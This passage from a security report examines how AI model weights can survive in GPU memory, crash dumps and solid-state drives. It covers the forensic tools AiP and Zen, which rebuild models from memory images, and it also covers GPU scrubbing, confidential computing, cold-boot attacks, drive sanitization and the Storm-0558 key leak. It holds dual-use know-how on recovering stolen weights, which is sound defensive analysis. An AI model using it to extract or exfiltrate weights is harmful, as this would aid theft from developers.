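Nobody appears to have published a broad repeat of the experiment since the fixes came out. Trail of Bits retested only a few Apple devices, before the disclosure. There is no public test of an AMD accelerator with the isolation mode on, or of the MI300X with it off. The claim that AMD's fix works therefore rests on AMD's own account and the driver's public source code.

The benchmark in *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* has no test for reading leftover local memory.

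In January 2026, Imagination Technologies (2026) disclosed a similar flaw that let ordinary programs obtain values left in registers by programs in a device's secure environment, which should be isolated from ordinary programs. The flaw affected versions of its driver kit up to 25.2, long after the company had fixed LeftoverLocals. Registers are as small and short-lived as local memory, so this leak would also be a slow way to collect weights.

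Trail of Bits released its test programs, so operators can check local memory themselves, in much the same way as global memory. They can run the test with the live service's settings and repeat it after each driver update. A clean result applies only to the chip, driver and configuration tested.

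## Rebuilding a model from a captured memory image

A model file labels each array of weights with its name and shape. A crash dump or memory image preserves a program's memory, where the weights are mixed in with billions of other numbers and the records that connect each array to a layer are stored separately. Two studies led by researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology show that software can still rebuild working models from such images, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

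The researchers wrote their tools for investigators. If a self-driving car misreads a sign and crashes, investigators may need to examine the model that was running at the time. The car's memory contains that model. The manufacturer's stored copy may be encrypted or in another country, and it won't match if the car kept training its model after delivery.

### From a Python program to a working model

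Most AI models run inside a Python program that uses a framework such as PyTorch or Google's TensorFlow for the mathematics. In *AI Psychiatry* (2024), Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues presented AiP, a tool that relies on the records this software must keep to run a model.

Python tracks the objects in a program so that it can free those no longer in use. AiP searches these objects for one that represents a model. From that object, it can read the order of the layers and the name and shape of each tensor. The framework keeps a separate record of the address where each tensor's weights begin. The address may be in host memory or in the accelerator's global memory, so AiP must determine which. It then creates an empty model with the same structure on the investigator's computer and loads the weights into it.

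Memory also contains records of tensors that the framework has released but not yet overwritten. These records can have plausible shapes, so AiP checks whether anything in the program still refers to them. AiP discarded 849 invalid records in one TensorFlow test and found none in the PyTorch tests.

The researchers captured a computer's entire 16 GB of main memory. To capture the memory of its GPU, an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, they then triggered a core dump by writing to the named pipe that NVIDIA's driver opens. Their results are direct evidence that a GPU core dump that includes global memory can contain usable weights.

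The tests of AiP covered five types of model in three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch, 30 models in all. The models recognised traffic signs (the LISA dataset), sorted small pictures into ten classes (CIFAR-10) or judged whether film reviews were positive (IMDB). AiP recovered every weight in all 30, and each rebuilt model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, including one that was right only 64.1% of the time.

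These models were tiny by current standards, with 0.9 million to 94.6 million weights. Recovery took from 74 seconds to nearly six hours, depending more on the framework than on model size. PyTorch links its records more directly, and none of its models took more than 11 minutes.

AiP also worked on models that were still training. The researchers captured two models ten times each, at five-minute intervals, and every rebuilt copy matched the original's accuracy at the time of capture. Writing to the pipe stops the program, so all the weights in a GPU dump come from the same instant. On a large cluster, an intruder would have to stop many machines at once to capture all the weights from the same instant.

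### Whether accelerator memory is enough by itself

The weights are stored in the GPU's global memory as consecutive arrays of plain numbers. Oygenblik and colleagues argue that the records in the host's main memory are needed to tell where one tensor ends and the next begins. The instructions for AiP therefore require both a main-memory image and a GPU dump if the model runs on a GPU.

Jain and colleagues disagree, arguing that frameworks lay out weights so regularly that an attacker can work out the layers and tensor shapes from the raw bytes. They propose a defence that scrambles this layout, so their case depends on the threat being real. Their clearest example is an earlier attack, Hermes, which rebuilt models exactly by recording the traffic between a host and its GPU. But that traffic carries information about the GPU kernels as well as data, so it gave Hermes more information than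 a memory dump alone would.

The two positions are compatible if they describe different attackers. An automatic tool working on an unfamiliar model needs the records in host memory. Someone who knows the architecture, perhaps because they work for the developer, already knows the shapes and only has to find the order. Large language models also repeat nearly the same layer dozens of times, which should make the pattern easier to spot.

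This matters most for weights left in an accelerator's global memory. Linux normally clears host memory between programs, so a thief who finds an uncleared accelerator gets the weights without the records that were in host memory. A GPU crash can be worse, because it can leave both a host dump and a GPU dump. Together, the two files could supply what AiP needs, but the researchers tested it on an image of the whole machine, not on a pair of crash dumps.

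### Why the weights also need their code

Weights are only the numbers in a calculation, and the model's code specifies the calculation. If a developer has invented a new kind of layer, standard software has no instructions for running it. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues) describes a drone whose model contains such a layer. AiP recovered all 9.3 million of the model's weights, but the recovered model would not run.

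Their tool Zen, presented in February 2026, also recovers the code from memory. It uses the compiled form that Python keeps of each function it has loaded, because the original source code is not in memory. In the drone's memory, Zen found 59,054 functions and narrowed them down to the 342 that implemented the model. It then compared the model's structure and code with a library of well-known public models. The closest match was YoloV5, which detects objects in pictures, so Zen could start from YoloV5's public code and patch in the drone maker's changes.

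The researchers tested Zen on seven public models and 14 customised versions of them. Zen matched all 21 to the right base model and ran them again, even where the developer had changed 83.3% of the functions. The largest was Meta's Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Without the recovered code, 13 of the 14 customised models could not be converted to ONNX, a common format for moving models between frameworks.

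The evidence is stronger for the vision models, whose scores were identical before and after recovery. For the three Llama models, the researchers tried 100 samples of text and judged by eye whether the output was reasonable, which could miss small errors in the weights. They describe capturing host memory but not GPU memory, so it is unclear where the Llama weights were during the capture. The computer's 64 GB of host memory could have held Llama 3, which needs 16 GB at two bytes per parameter.

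RAND suggested that a thief might infer a model's architecture from its weights. Zen's results support this only for some models. One customised version of YoloV8 was structurally closer to YoloV5 (a similarity of 0.58, where 1 is identical) than to YoloV8 itself (0.46), and only a comparison of the code identified its base correctly. But Llama 3 scored 0.99 against Llama 2 on structure, although much of the code had changed. A stolen language model with a common design might therefore run on public software with small changes, while an unusual one would need its own code.

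Zen would help less with a model a company designed entirely in-house. The compiled functions would still be in memory, but no public base model would exist to supply the surrounding libraries and settings. An insider with access to the company's code would not have this problem.

### Why encrypted files don't prevent recovery

Many developers encrypt their weight files, which protects the weights if someone steals a drive or copies a file. But the serving program has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, and *Achieving Zen* points out that both weights and code are then in memory in readable form. If the program crashes and the system writes a dump to an unencrypted drive, the dump contains a readable copy of the weights.

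Disguising the model offers little more protection. A developer can rename its layers or add misleading code, but the framework still has to find the real weights and send them to the GPU. Oygenblik and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could defeat AiP by redesigning the framework and the GPU software beneath it, but few would do so just to make theft harder.

### Larger models and less convenient images

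Both tools worked on complete images of single computers that ran common Python frameworks. A model with one trillion parameters is 125 times the size of the largest one tested, and a company would serve it across several accelerators or machines. Some of these differences would only make the model harder to rebuild, while others would prevent it.

| Situation | Difficulty | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
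| Model split across many machines | Each image describes only one shard | More work, if every shard is available |
| Serving program not written in Python | The records have a different layout | More work, perhaps a lot for a private program |
| Quantized weights | Several numbers may share a byte, with scaling factors stored separately | More work |
| Memory changed during the capture | Some records no longer agree | More work, and possibly some losses |
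| Truncated dump | Some weights or records are missing | Stops recovery of the missing weights |
| Data left after the program ended | Host records are probably gone | Uncertain; easier if the architecture is known |
| Memory encrypted by hardware | The image contains encrypted data | Stops recovery without the key |

The judgements in the last column are inferences, because neither study tested these cases, but the studies do give some idea of the work involved. AiP's developers needed only three to five new descriptions of data structures to support another version of a framework. A new framework would need more, and Zen's developers expect that programs written in C or C++ would take "dedicated engineering effort". For an entirely private framework, someone would first have to work out how it arranges its data in memory.

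Quantized weights should be only a modest obstacle. AiP checks that each array has as many numbers as its shape implies, and weights packed into a 4-bit format would fail that check. But most such formats are public, and even if the format is private, the code that unpacks the weights has to be on the machine.

A running program keeps changing its records while its memory is being copied, and copying takes longer on large servers. A server with 2 TB of host memory has about 125 times as much to copy as the computer in the AiP tests. The weights of a model in service don't change, so a slow capture would mostly corrupt the captured copy of the records that locate them.

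Truncation is a more serious obstacle, because software cannot restore weights that the system never wrote to the dump. Under systemd's default cap of 32 GiB, a dump from a large model server might lack most of the weights, as well as the records needed to interpret the rest.

### What part of a model is worth

A language model needs all its layers, in a fixed order, to turn a prompt into the next token. A training machine that holds only 20 consecutive layers from the middle of a model cannot produce text from them. In other setups, each machine holds a slice of every layer, so one machine's slice is not enough to compute even one layer's output.

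Training software routinely joins shards of the same version to produce a finished model. The practical difficulty for a thief is reaching enough machines to collect every shard.

Shards from different points in training do not match exactly. Engineers have studied mixing them because this could save storage. If some layers barely change between checkpoints, a training job could save only the others, then rebuild a full checkpoint after a failure from layers saved at different times.

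In *LLMTailor*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested such "Frankenstein" checkpoints on two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. They combined the odd-numbered layers from one checkpoint with the even-numbered layers from the next, saved 50 or 100 training steps later, and continued training. The final loss, a measure of the model's errors, was the same to two decimal places as in uninterrupted training. Most test scores stayed within a point, but scores on a set of medical questions fell from 89 to 87 for one model and from 75 to 72 for the other.

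In a second experiment, the researchers saved some layers only a fifth as often, so the mismatch could be larger. One model did clearly worse, with its medical score falling from 89 to 84, but the other improved on most tests. All these scores come from models that had trained further after the layers were mixed, which could have repaired some of the damage. A thief who ran a mixed copy without further training would not get that benefit.

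A later study by the same group, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LayerCheck*, gives a better idea of how large the mismatch is. After each training step, their software calculates how far a layer has moved:

relative change = average size of the changes ÷ average size of the weights

The method adds up the changes to each layer and saves the layer when the total reaches 0.1%, which took about 200 steps for most layers. Layers saved a few hundred steps apart were therefore almost identical. The researchers interrupted the training of a 7-billion-parameter model three times and restarted it each time from layers saved at different steps. The loss stayed within 0.54% of that of an uninterrupted run.

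When Sun and colleagues let layers change ten times as much before saving them, the loss could be slightly higher just after a restart, but the gap did not grow. The loss just after a restart is the closest available evidence of how a mixed model performs before further training repairs it. They also argue mathematically that the mismatch has a limited effect, but the argument assumes a much simpler kind of loss than language models have, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

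Both studies adjusted models that had already been trained. Weights probably change much faster early in a model's original training, so shards captured hundreds of steps apart then might fit together badly. The researchers also mixed whole, internally consistent layers. Their results do not show what happens when slices of the same layer come from different steps, which could occur if a thief collected shards from a cluster that divides every layer.

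The experiments in *LLMTailor* did not remove any layers, but the paper cites earlier research that found the first several layers and the last two have the greatest effect on a model's reasoning. A copy missing a few middle layers may therefore be more useful than one missing the beginning or end, though it would probably still need repair.

A partial copy is more useful to a thief if the rest of the model is public. Many companies adapt an openly published model instead of training their own from scratch. A thief who had half the layers of an adapted model could try to fill in the rest from the public original. The results with mixed layers suggest that this might work if the company's training had changed the weights only slightly, although neither study tested it. A single recovered shard poses less risk to a developer that trained its model from scratch and never published it.

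## How memory and drives are cleared, and how well clearing works

A thief can rebuild a model only from weights that are still readable, so the danger of an incidental copy depends on how soon and thoroughly it is erased. A GPU driver can fill an accelerator's memory with zeros within seconds. Solid-state drives are harder to clear because they can keep old data in places that ordinary software cannot reach.

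### What GPU drivers do with released memory

In 2018, Mittal and colleagues noted that GPU manufacturers did not document what happened to memory after a program released it. NVIDIA has since published the source code of its Linux kernel driver. According to a comment in a 2023 copy of the memory-management code, the driver by default overwrites memory when a program releases it, on GK110 and later chips. GK110 came out in 2012, so this default covers every NVIDIA accelerator that companies now use for large models. The two cards that leaked data in *CUDA Leaks* had earlier chips.

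A related file in NVIDIA's code shows how scrubbing works.

1. When a program releases memory, the driver divides it into pages and adds them to a numbered list of scrubbing tasks.
2. The GPU overwrites the pages in the background, normally with its copy engine, the hardware that moves data around.
3. The driver checks which tasks have finished and returns those pages to the supply of free memory.
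4. If a program asks for memory that is still on the list, the driver makes it wait until enough pages are clean.

A program that exits or crashes gives up all its memory, so its pages should go through the same steps. NVIDIA's larger chips can run in Multi-Instance GPU mode, which divides one GPU into partitions with separate memory. The driver then sets up scrubbing for each partition's memory. The code also has a separate way to track scrubbing for virtual GPUs.

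The source code is better evidence than the forum recollections about NVIDIA's current behaviour, but it shows only what the driver should do. An administrator can turn off scrubbing with a driver setting. When the driver shuts down its scrubber, it waits for unfinished tasks only up to a time limit, then logs an error and continues. If the whole server hangs or its operating system crashes, the driver can't scrub the memory, which keeps its contents until a reset or a power cut.

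AMD's current drivers also wipe global memory when it is released, but they clear local memory and registers only in the optional isolation mode. Like NVIDIA, AMD wipes memory in the background, which Kuehling expected to avoid a major loss of performance.

### How long it takes to clear an accelerator

The shortest possible time is the amount of memory divided by the speed at which the chip can write to it. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 GB of global memory and moves about 3.35 TB per second:

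80 GB ÷ 3,350 GB per second ≈ 0.024 seconds

One accelerator in a DGX B300 has 288 GB of memory, but that memory is also faster, at about 8 TB per second, so clearing it takes at least 36 milliseconds. Loading a large model takes a minute or more, so neither delay would matter.

By contrast, the older paper *EraseMe* (Fang, Doroslovački and Venkataramani, 2019) put the time needed to clear GPU memory at several seconds to minutes, and argued that this was too slow for a device built for speed. Its figures came from a later edition of *CUDA Leaks* and are inconsistent. The paper gives 20 seconds for 512 MB in one place, 20 seconds for all 2 GB of a GeForce GT 640 in another, and 20 to 80 seconds for the whole memory of various machines in a third.

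Even 2 GB in 20 seconds is only 0.1 GB per second. The memory on a GT 640 can move tens of gigabytes per second, so the delay must have come mostly from the researchers' clearing method. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how fast a driver can clear memory with the GPU's own copying hardware.

Fang and colleagues proposed to save time by erasing only the memory pages that seemed to contain information. Extra circuits in the memory would measure how varied each page's contents were, and the operating system would erase the most varied pages. They tested the idea on text that a document viewer had left in the memory of an AMD graphics card. Erasing the most varied 20% of pages cut the accuracy of the recovered text from 80 to less than 10 on a 100-point scale. The method suits documents because they are mostly blank background, but it would save almost no time with weights, because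 nearly every page of a weight file is full of varied numbers.

Timings posted on NVIDIA's forum give a more realistic idea of the delay clearing causes today. In *16GB cudaMalloc() on A10 (24GB) takes ~300-400ms after previous cudaFree*, a user's program repeatedly reserved 16 GB on an NVIDIA A10, released it and requested it again. The request took 300 to 400 milliseconds if it came within a tenth of a second of the release, but only 20 to 30 milliseconds if the program waited a second first. The user suspected that the driver was still clearing the memory. Someone who replied doubted that NVIDIA would postpone clearing this way, but the published source code, which includes a list of tasks and a waiting step, supports the user's explanation.

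If scrubbing caused the whole delay, the driver was clearing roughly 30 to 50 GB per second, less than a tenth of the A10's memory bandwidth. At that rate, an H100 would take about two seconds and one of the DGX B300's accelerators six to nine, though newer chips would probably be faster. Either way, the actual time is far closer to the 24-millisecond minimum than to the minutes in *EraseMe*, so an operator has no strong performance reason to turn scrubbing off.

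### Host memory and the end of a job

By default, Linux clears released host memory only when it gives the pages to another program. A server that stops running a model and then sits idle could therefore still have the weights in its free memory days later, and a memory image would include them.

Since version 5.3, Linux has had a setting called init_on_free, which clears memory as soon as its owner releases it. A companion setting, init_on_alloc, clears memory on allocation, including memory that the kernel reserves for its own use. According to the kernel's configuration notes, clearing on allocation usually reduces performance by less than 1%, while clearing on release reduces it by 3–5%. Clearing on release slows the system more because the processor has to fetch memory that it has not used recently.

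For weights, clearing on release is the more useful of the two, because it shortens the time in which a memory image could capture them. It does not clear copies in memory that Linux has not released, such as weights in the page cache or a checkpoint on a RAM disk.

Job schedulers, the programs that decide which job runs on which machine, mostly clean up files and processes. Slurm, which many research clusters use, can run a script called an epilog when a job ends. The administrator writes this script, which may stop leftover processes, delete temporary files, reset the GPUs or do nothing. An optional Slurm plugin gives each job its own /tmp and /dev/shm and removes them afterwards. Kubernetes deletes a pod's temporary volumes when the pod leaves the machine, but not files the pod wrote to an ordinary directory on the host.

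Deleting those files frees their space but does not overwrite their data. Both schedulers ordinarily rely on the GPU driver to clear accelerator memory, so an epilog script finishing without errors does not show whether the driver erased the weights.

### Confidential computing

Clearing protects weights only after a job has finished. While the job runs, a server administrator can normally read the accelerator's memory through the connection the host uses to control it. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to block access by the administrator, the host's operating system and anyone who has taken control of either.

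A confidential job runs in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host cannot read. NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with the H100. NVIDIA has published few details of the design, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) worked out much of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100. The weights are unencrypted in the H100's global memory, where the chip calculates with them, so their secrecy there depends on a hardware firewall that blocks the host.

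| Where the weights are | Protection in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Host memory of the virtual machine | Encrypted with a key unique to that virtual machine |
| Connection between host and GPU | Weights encrypted, though the shared buffers also hold some unencrypted control data |
| Global memory of an H100 | Unencrypted, but the firewall blocks the host |
| Connections between several H100s | Unencrypted |
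| The virtual machine's drive | Encrypted only if its user sets this up |

The H100's memory is in the same package as the GPU chip, so a thief cannot easily attach a probe to it. Some other GPUs have separate memory chips on the circuit board. According to NVIDIA's release notes, confidential mode on one of these, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, also encrypts traffic between the GPU and its memory.

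Gu and colleagues tested part of the firewall by reading all 4.2 million positions in the address range that the host uses for the GPU's control registers. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, only 1,042 positions (0.02%) did. The researchers could not tell what those positions were for and called on NVIDIA to explain them. The firewall also blocks the host from the protected part of global memory, which contains the weights.

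Turning the mode on or off requires a GPU reset. The reset locks the GPU's memory until firmware has scrubbed that memory, the registers and the small memories inside the chip, according to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023). The GPU wipes the session's encryption keys when the virtual machine closes or the GPU resets. Gu and colleagues add that the reset erases the GPU's memory before the host can access it again.

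The GPU also scrubs memory during a session, whenever a program releases it. The driver's normal route for sending commands is not secure here because it runs through memory that the host controls. The driver therefore splits a large block into smaller pieces and cryptographically signs the command to clear each one. A security processor on the GPU checks the signature, overwrites the piece with zeros and reports back.

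Gu and colleagues found two weaknesses in this arrangement. The host can read the commands, which show when scrubbing takes place, and it can tamper with the reports that a piece is finished. A false report might lead the driver to reuse memory before it has been scrubbed. The researchers did not recover any data this way. In their setup a single virtual machine had the whole GPU, so the next program to receive the memory would have belonged to the same user. The final reset would still wipe everything before another customer used the GPU.

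In confidential mode, an administrator who saves a snapshot of the virtual machine from outside gets encrypted memory, which is useless without the key. GPU core dumps work only in the developer mode, which keeps the encryption but reopens the paths that debugging tools need. Nertney also explains that full confidential mode disables JTAG, an interface that lets engineers examine a chip directly. But a program that crashes inside the virtual machine can still write an ordinary core dump to the virtual machine's own drive, and any weights in that dump are readable. The user has to encrypt the drive or turn the dumps off.

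The mode also depends on the processor's technology for confidential virtual machines. Gu and colleagues cite 12 studies that found security flaws in AMD's and Intel's versions. An intruder who gets inside the virtual machine can reach the GPU as its owner would.

Large models were hard to serve on the first version because the researchers' machine could assign only one GPU to a confidential job. Later software supports several GPUs but leaves the connections between H100s unencrypted for speed. NVIDIA now advertises a version for its Vera Rubin racks that covers 72 GPUs and the links between them. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* puts the speed at up to 98% of an unprotected system's, but this is the company's own figure, and Gu and colleagues studied only the H100.

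### Data that survives a power cut

The usual kind of memory chip, DRAM, stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away unless the computer keeps refreshing it. In *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues showed that after losing power, ordinary computer memory lost its contents over seconds at normal temperatures, and far more slowly when cold. They cooled memory modules to about −50 °C by spraying them with an upside-down can of compressed air, and typically found that fewer than 1% of the bits had changed after ten minutes without power. An attacker could move a cooled module to another computer and read it, which is called a cold-boot attack.

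They targeted encryption keys, which are only a few dozen bytes long and which software can often repair. Errors would do more damage to weights. If 1% of bits were wrong at random, about 15% of two-byte weights would contain at least one error, and an error in some positions can make a weight billions of times too large. A thief could look for impossible values in a damaged copy and replace them, but nobody in that study tried to recover a model.

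Newer memory made cold boot attacks harder but did not end them. Gruhn and Müller (2013), in *On the Practicability of Cold Boot Attacks*, succeeded with two older types of memory but not with DDR3, the newest at the time. Processors had also begun to scramble data sent to memory, mainly for electrical reasons. Bauer, Gruhn and Freiling (2016) undid the scrambling on DDR3 in *Lest We Forget*, and Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues (2017) did so on DDR4 in *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot*.

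These experiments used personal computers, so they do not show how long memory in a current AI server retains data. That memory runs hot and may be of a different type. Many server processors can now encrypt all of host memory with a key they create at start-up. If this encryption is on, the data in a stolen module is unreadable once the key is gone.

On the H100 and similar chips, accelerator memory is stacked and sealed inside the same package as the processor, so an attacker cannot remove it and plug it in elsewhere. Gu and colleagues point out that opening the package would carry a high risk of destroying the chip. An attacker would have more success with a restart that never cuts the power, because the memory may keep its charge. Early experiments found data on GPUs this way after a restart with error correction off. NVIDIA's lock on the H100 guards against this by blocking all reads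 of the memory from the reset until the scrub ends.

### Why solid-state drives keep deleted files

When someone deletes a file, the file system marks its space as free and removes the entry that pointed to it. The data remain until other data overwrite them. On an old magnetic disk, a program could destroy them by writing to the same location.

Overwriting data does not reliably erase it from the flash memory in solid-state drives. Flash stores data in pages of several kilobytes but can erase them only in much larger blocks. The drive's controller therefore cannot change a page in place. It writes the new version to an empty page elsewhere and updates an internal map. The old page remains in the flash, where the computer can no longer address it, until the controller needs the whole block and erases it. Drives also have spare space that the computer cannot address, which the controller uses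 to spread wear evenly and replace worn-out blocks.

An operating system can use a command, usually called TRIM, to tell a drive which locations no longer contain files. The drive may then immediately return zeros for those locations, even though the data remain in its chips until the controller erases them. How long that takes depends on how busy the drive is. A cache drive that constantly takes in new datasets will soon reuse its blocks, but a deleted checkpoint on a server in storage could last for years.

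The thief in this case needs the physical drive and, usually, equipment to read its chips directly. An intruder with only a login cannot bypass the controller's map.

### What tests of drives found

In *Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011) measured how much data survived erasing. They filled drives with recognisable patterns, tried to erase them by various standard methods, then opened the drives and read the memory chips with hardware they had built. Before any erasing, they found up to 16 old copies of some files.

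Every attempt to erase a single file from the solid-state drives by overwriting it failed, and between 4% and 75% of the file's contents remained. Overwriting the entire drive twice usually worked, but on one drive about 1 GB, or 1% of its data, was still there after 20 passes.

Built-in erase commands should work better, because the drive's controller can reach pages that the computer cannot. Eight of the 12 drives the researchers tested reported support for such a command. One of the eight encrypted its contents, so the researchers could not check the result. Only four of the other seven erased their data reliably. Two had a fault that usually stopped the command from working, though they correctly reported the failure. The last reported success but had erased nothing.

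In principle, a drive that encrypts everything can be cleared by destroying only its key. In *Self-Encrypting Deception* (2019), Meijer and van Gastel reverse-engineered the firmware of several consumer drives from Crucial and Samsung and found that on many of them the owner's password did not really protect the key. Someone who had one of these drives could alter its firmware and read the data without a password.

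They found that setting a password on the Samsung 840 EVO might not destroy the unprotected copy of its key. The drive replaced that copy with a protected one, but it stored its keys in flash and moved them around to spread wear, so the old copy could still be in the chips, just as old pages of a file can be.

These were all consumer drives, and they are now old. The drives in an AI server use a newer interface with a purpose-built sanitize command, so these failure rates do not apply to them. There is still reason to check that clearing worked, because a drive that reported success with its data intact looked exactly like one that had been cleared. Outside data centres, reused memory is also still sometimes poorly cleared. In 2021, Schneider, Freiling and colleagues recovered earlier owners' data from memory chips that manufacturers had reused in cheap new USB sticks.

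### Clear, purge and destroy

The main American guidance on erasing drives is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its second revision (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. NIST defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so an owner first has to decide who might try to recover the data. Cyber Compliance Watch's summary of the revision overstates this definition by describing the result as secure regardless of effort.

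The guidance distinguishes three levels.

| Level | What it involves | Whom it should stop | Can the drive be used again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwriting, or a reset, through the drive's ordinary interface | Someone with ordinary software | Yes |
| Purge | Erasing every block with the drive's own command, or destroying the encryption key | Someone with a laboratory | Usually |
| Destroy | Physical destruction, such as incineration | Someone with a laboratory | No |

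Clearing covers only the space that the computer can address. On a flash drive, it may miss the spare space and old pages that Wei and colleagues read. Purging is the sensible minimum before a drive that has held a valuable model's weights leaves the building.

The new revision concentrates on how an organisation should run a sanitization programme and gives less detail on hands-on technique. For details of each kind of drive, it refers readers to other standards, mainly IEEE 2883, which the engineering body IEEE published in 2022. IEEE 2883 uses much the same three levels and lists the commands that achieve them on each type of device, including the NVMe drives in AI servers. It was written with flash in mind, whereas much of the older advice about repeated overwriting was written for magnetic disks.

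Neither document helps much with memory, because the guidance is mainly about media that keep their data without power, and a server's DRAM loses its data soon after the power goes off. The documents also don't help with a copy that its owner doesn't know about, since a sanitization programme begins with a list of the media that hold sensitive data.

### Overwriting a drive or destroying its key

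Overwriting takes time in proportion to the size of the drive. For a 7.68 TB drive that can write 5 GB per second:

7,680 GB ÷ 5 GB per second = 1,536 seconds, or about 26 minutes

A server can overwrite all its drives at once, so clearing the full set need not take longer than clearing one drive. But leaving accelerators idle for 26 minutes between jobs is expensive, and each overwrite wears the flash. Manufacturers rate many data-centre drives for about one complete write per day over five years, so overwriting such a drive daily between jobs would use up its whole write allowance on erasing.

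Cryptographic erase, which destroys the key of an encrypted drive, avoids both drawbacks. A typical key is 32 bytes, and replacing it takes seconds at most, whatever the size of the drive. All the old pages, including those in the spare space, become unreadable at once. NIST counts it as a form of purging.

Destroying the encryption key clears a drive only if the drive was encrypting its contents before any weights were written to it. Otherwise, some pages may be unencrypted. No other copy of the key can remain, whether in a backup, in a key-management system or, as with the Samsung drive, in a worn area of the flash memory. The owner also has to trust the manufacturer's encryption, because a drive with a new key and a drive with a badly hidden old one both return meaningless data when read from outside.

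Operators can reduce that dependence by encrypting in software, with a random key that exists only in host memory. Every restart then loses the key and leaves the drive's contents unreadable, without anyone having to erase them. This suits caches and temporary checkpoints, which the server can fetch again. An operator retiring a drive can also destroy the key and then run the drive's block-erase command.

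### What cloud providers say they do

Large cloud companies publish descriptions of how they clear memory and drives, in varying detail. AWS says that when a customer's virtual machine releases host memory, its software sets that memory to zero before anyone else can use it. AWS uses cryptographic erase for the local NVMe drives in its servers. The hardware encrypts each drive with a unique key and destroys the key when the customer stops or terminates the machine. Google Cloud encrypts stored data by default and describes destroying keys as one of its ways of deleting data. Microsoft says it follows NIST's guidance when disposing of drives from its Azure data centres.

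These statements concern host memory and drives. When a customer rents a whole GPU, the driver that clears the GPU's memory normally runs inside the customer's own virtual machine, where the customer can change its settings or crash it. The provider therefore needs to clear the memory itself, for example by resetting the GPU, before the next customer uses it.

Apple has published a more complete account for Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs AI requests too large for its phones and computers. Each server creates new random keys for its data drive at every restart and does not store them, so data written before a restart is unreadable afterward. The software deletes a user's data once it has answered the request. It also periodically replaces the processes that handle this data, in case one has mistakenly kept some in memory. Apple left remote login and debugging tools out of the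 servers' software and permits only predefined types of logs. These restrictions should prevent most of the debugging files that leave weights on disk in other systems.

Apple designed these measures to protect users' requests. A server needs the weights after each restart, so the system has to store them or fetch them again. An AI company could still apply the same approach to temporary copies of weights. The service began on Apple's own chips, and NVIDIA says its confidential-computing technology will help expand the service.

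Outsiders can test these promises to different degrees. Auditors examine the big providers' controls for certificates such as SOC 2, and customers can usually see the reports under a confidentiality agreement. Such an audit establishes that a company has a process and follows it, which is different from taking a used drive apart to look for data. Apple publishes its server software so that researchers can inspect it and run it on a simulated server. Before sending a request, a user's device also checks that the server is running published software. These measures provide stronger assurance than a written policy, but researchers still cannot examine the memory of a live machine.

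Customers can partly test the clearing of accelerator memory themselves by searching global memory for leftover data at the start of a rental. This would show whether the previous tenant's data had reached them, but not whether the next tenant will be able to read theirs.

### Clearing between one customer's own jobs

Providers do most of their clearing when a machine passes from one customer to another. AWS destroys the key to a local drive when the customer stops or terminates the virtual machine, but not when the customer restarts it. A company that rents the same servers for a year could run hundreds of jobs on them without triggering the erasure. Files from the first job would still be on the drives during the last one unless the company deleted them, and even deleted files might remain in the flash memory.

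Accelerator memory is an exception because the driver clears it whenever a program releases it, regardless of who owns the next program. A researcher who starts a job after a colleague's should therefore find zeros in global memory, at least on NVIDIA's chips and AMD's Instinct accelerators, but might find the colleague's checkpoint on the local drive.

Scrubbing on release does not cover memory that a program keeps for reuse. The forum user with the slow A10 removed the delay by setting NVIDIA's software to keep released memory in the program's own pool. A serving program that switches between models may likewise keep part of an old model in memory until the program exits, and a GPU core dump taken before then would save that part to disk.

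A company that worries about its own staff or an intruder, rather than the next tenant, has to arrange its own clearing. It can restart serving programs when it changes models, turn on Linux's clearing of released memory, and encrypt local drives with a key that it replaces after each job. These steps take few resources, but the provider's certificates do not cover them, and Linux and the common schedulers do not do them by default.

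## Reported incidents and flaws involving memory dumps

The best-documented leaks through memory dumps involve cryptographic keys, passwords and private messages, not model weights. They still show that a dump can move from a restricted system to one that more people can access, and that little evidence may remain afterwards.

### The signing key in the Storm-0558 case

In May and June 2023, hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. Investigators linked the group to the Chinese government. Its victims included the US Commerce Secretary, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, the group used a stolen signing key. Microsoft uses such keys to sign tokens, which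 prove that a user has logged in, so anyone who holds a key can forge tokens. Microsoft had created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let its email service for organisations accept it too.

Microsoft's policy was that signing keys should never leave its isolated production network. Its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) gave this account of how one left that network.

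1. In April 2021, a system that signed consumer tokens crashed and left a crash dump.
2. Microsoft's software should have removed sensitive data from the dump, but a race condition (a fault that depends on the timing of events) allowed the key to remain.
3. Nobody noticed the key, and the dump went from the isolated network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which had internet access.
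4. Microsoft's tools for finding stray credentials missed the key there as well.
5. Storm-0558 took over the account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment.

Microsoft called this the "most probable mechanism" because it had not kept its logs long enough to confirm the theft itself. But it presented the earlier steps, including the key's presence in the dump, as findings.

### Microsoft's correction

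On 12 March 2024, Microsoft added a correction to the same page, saying it had not found a crash dump that contained the key. It also said the race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the dump could contain the key. Microsoft had described moving the dump as consistent with its standard process. It explained that this meant only that its rules did not prohibit the move at the time, which they now do.

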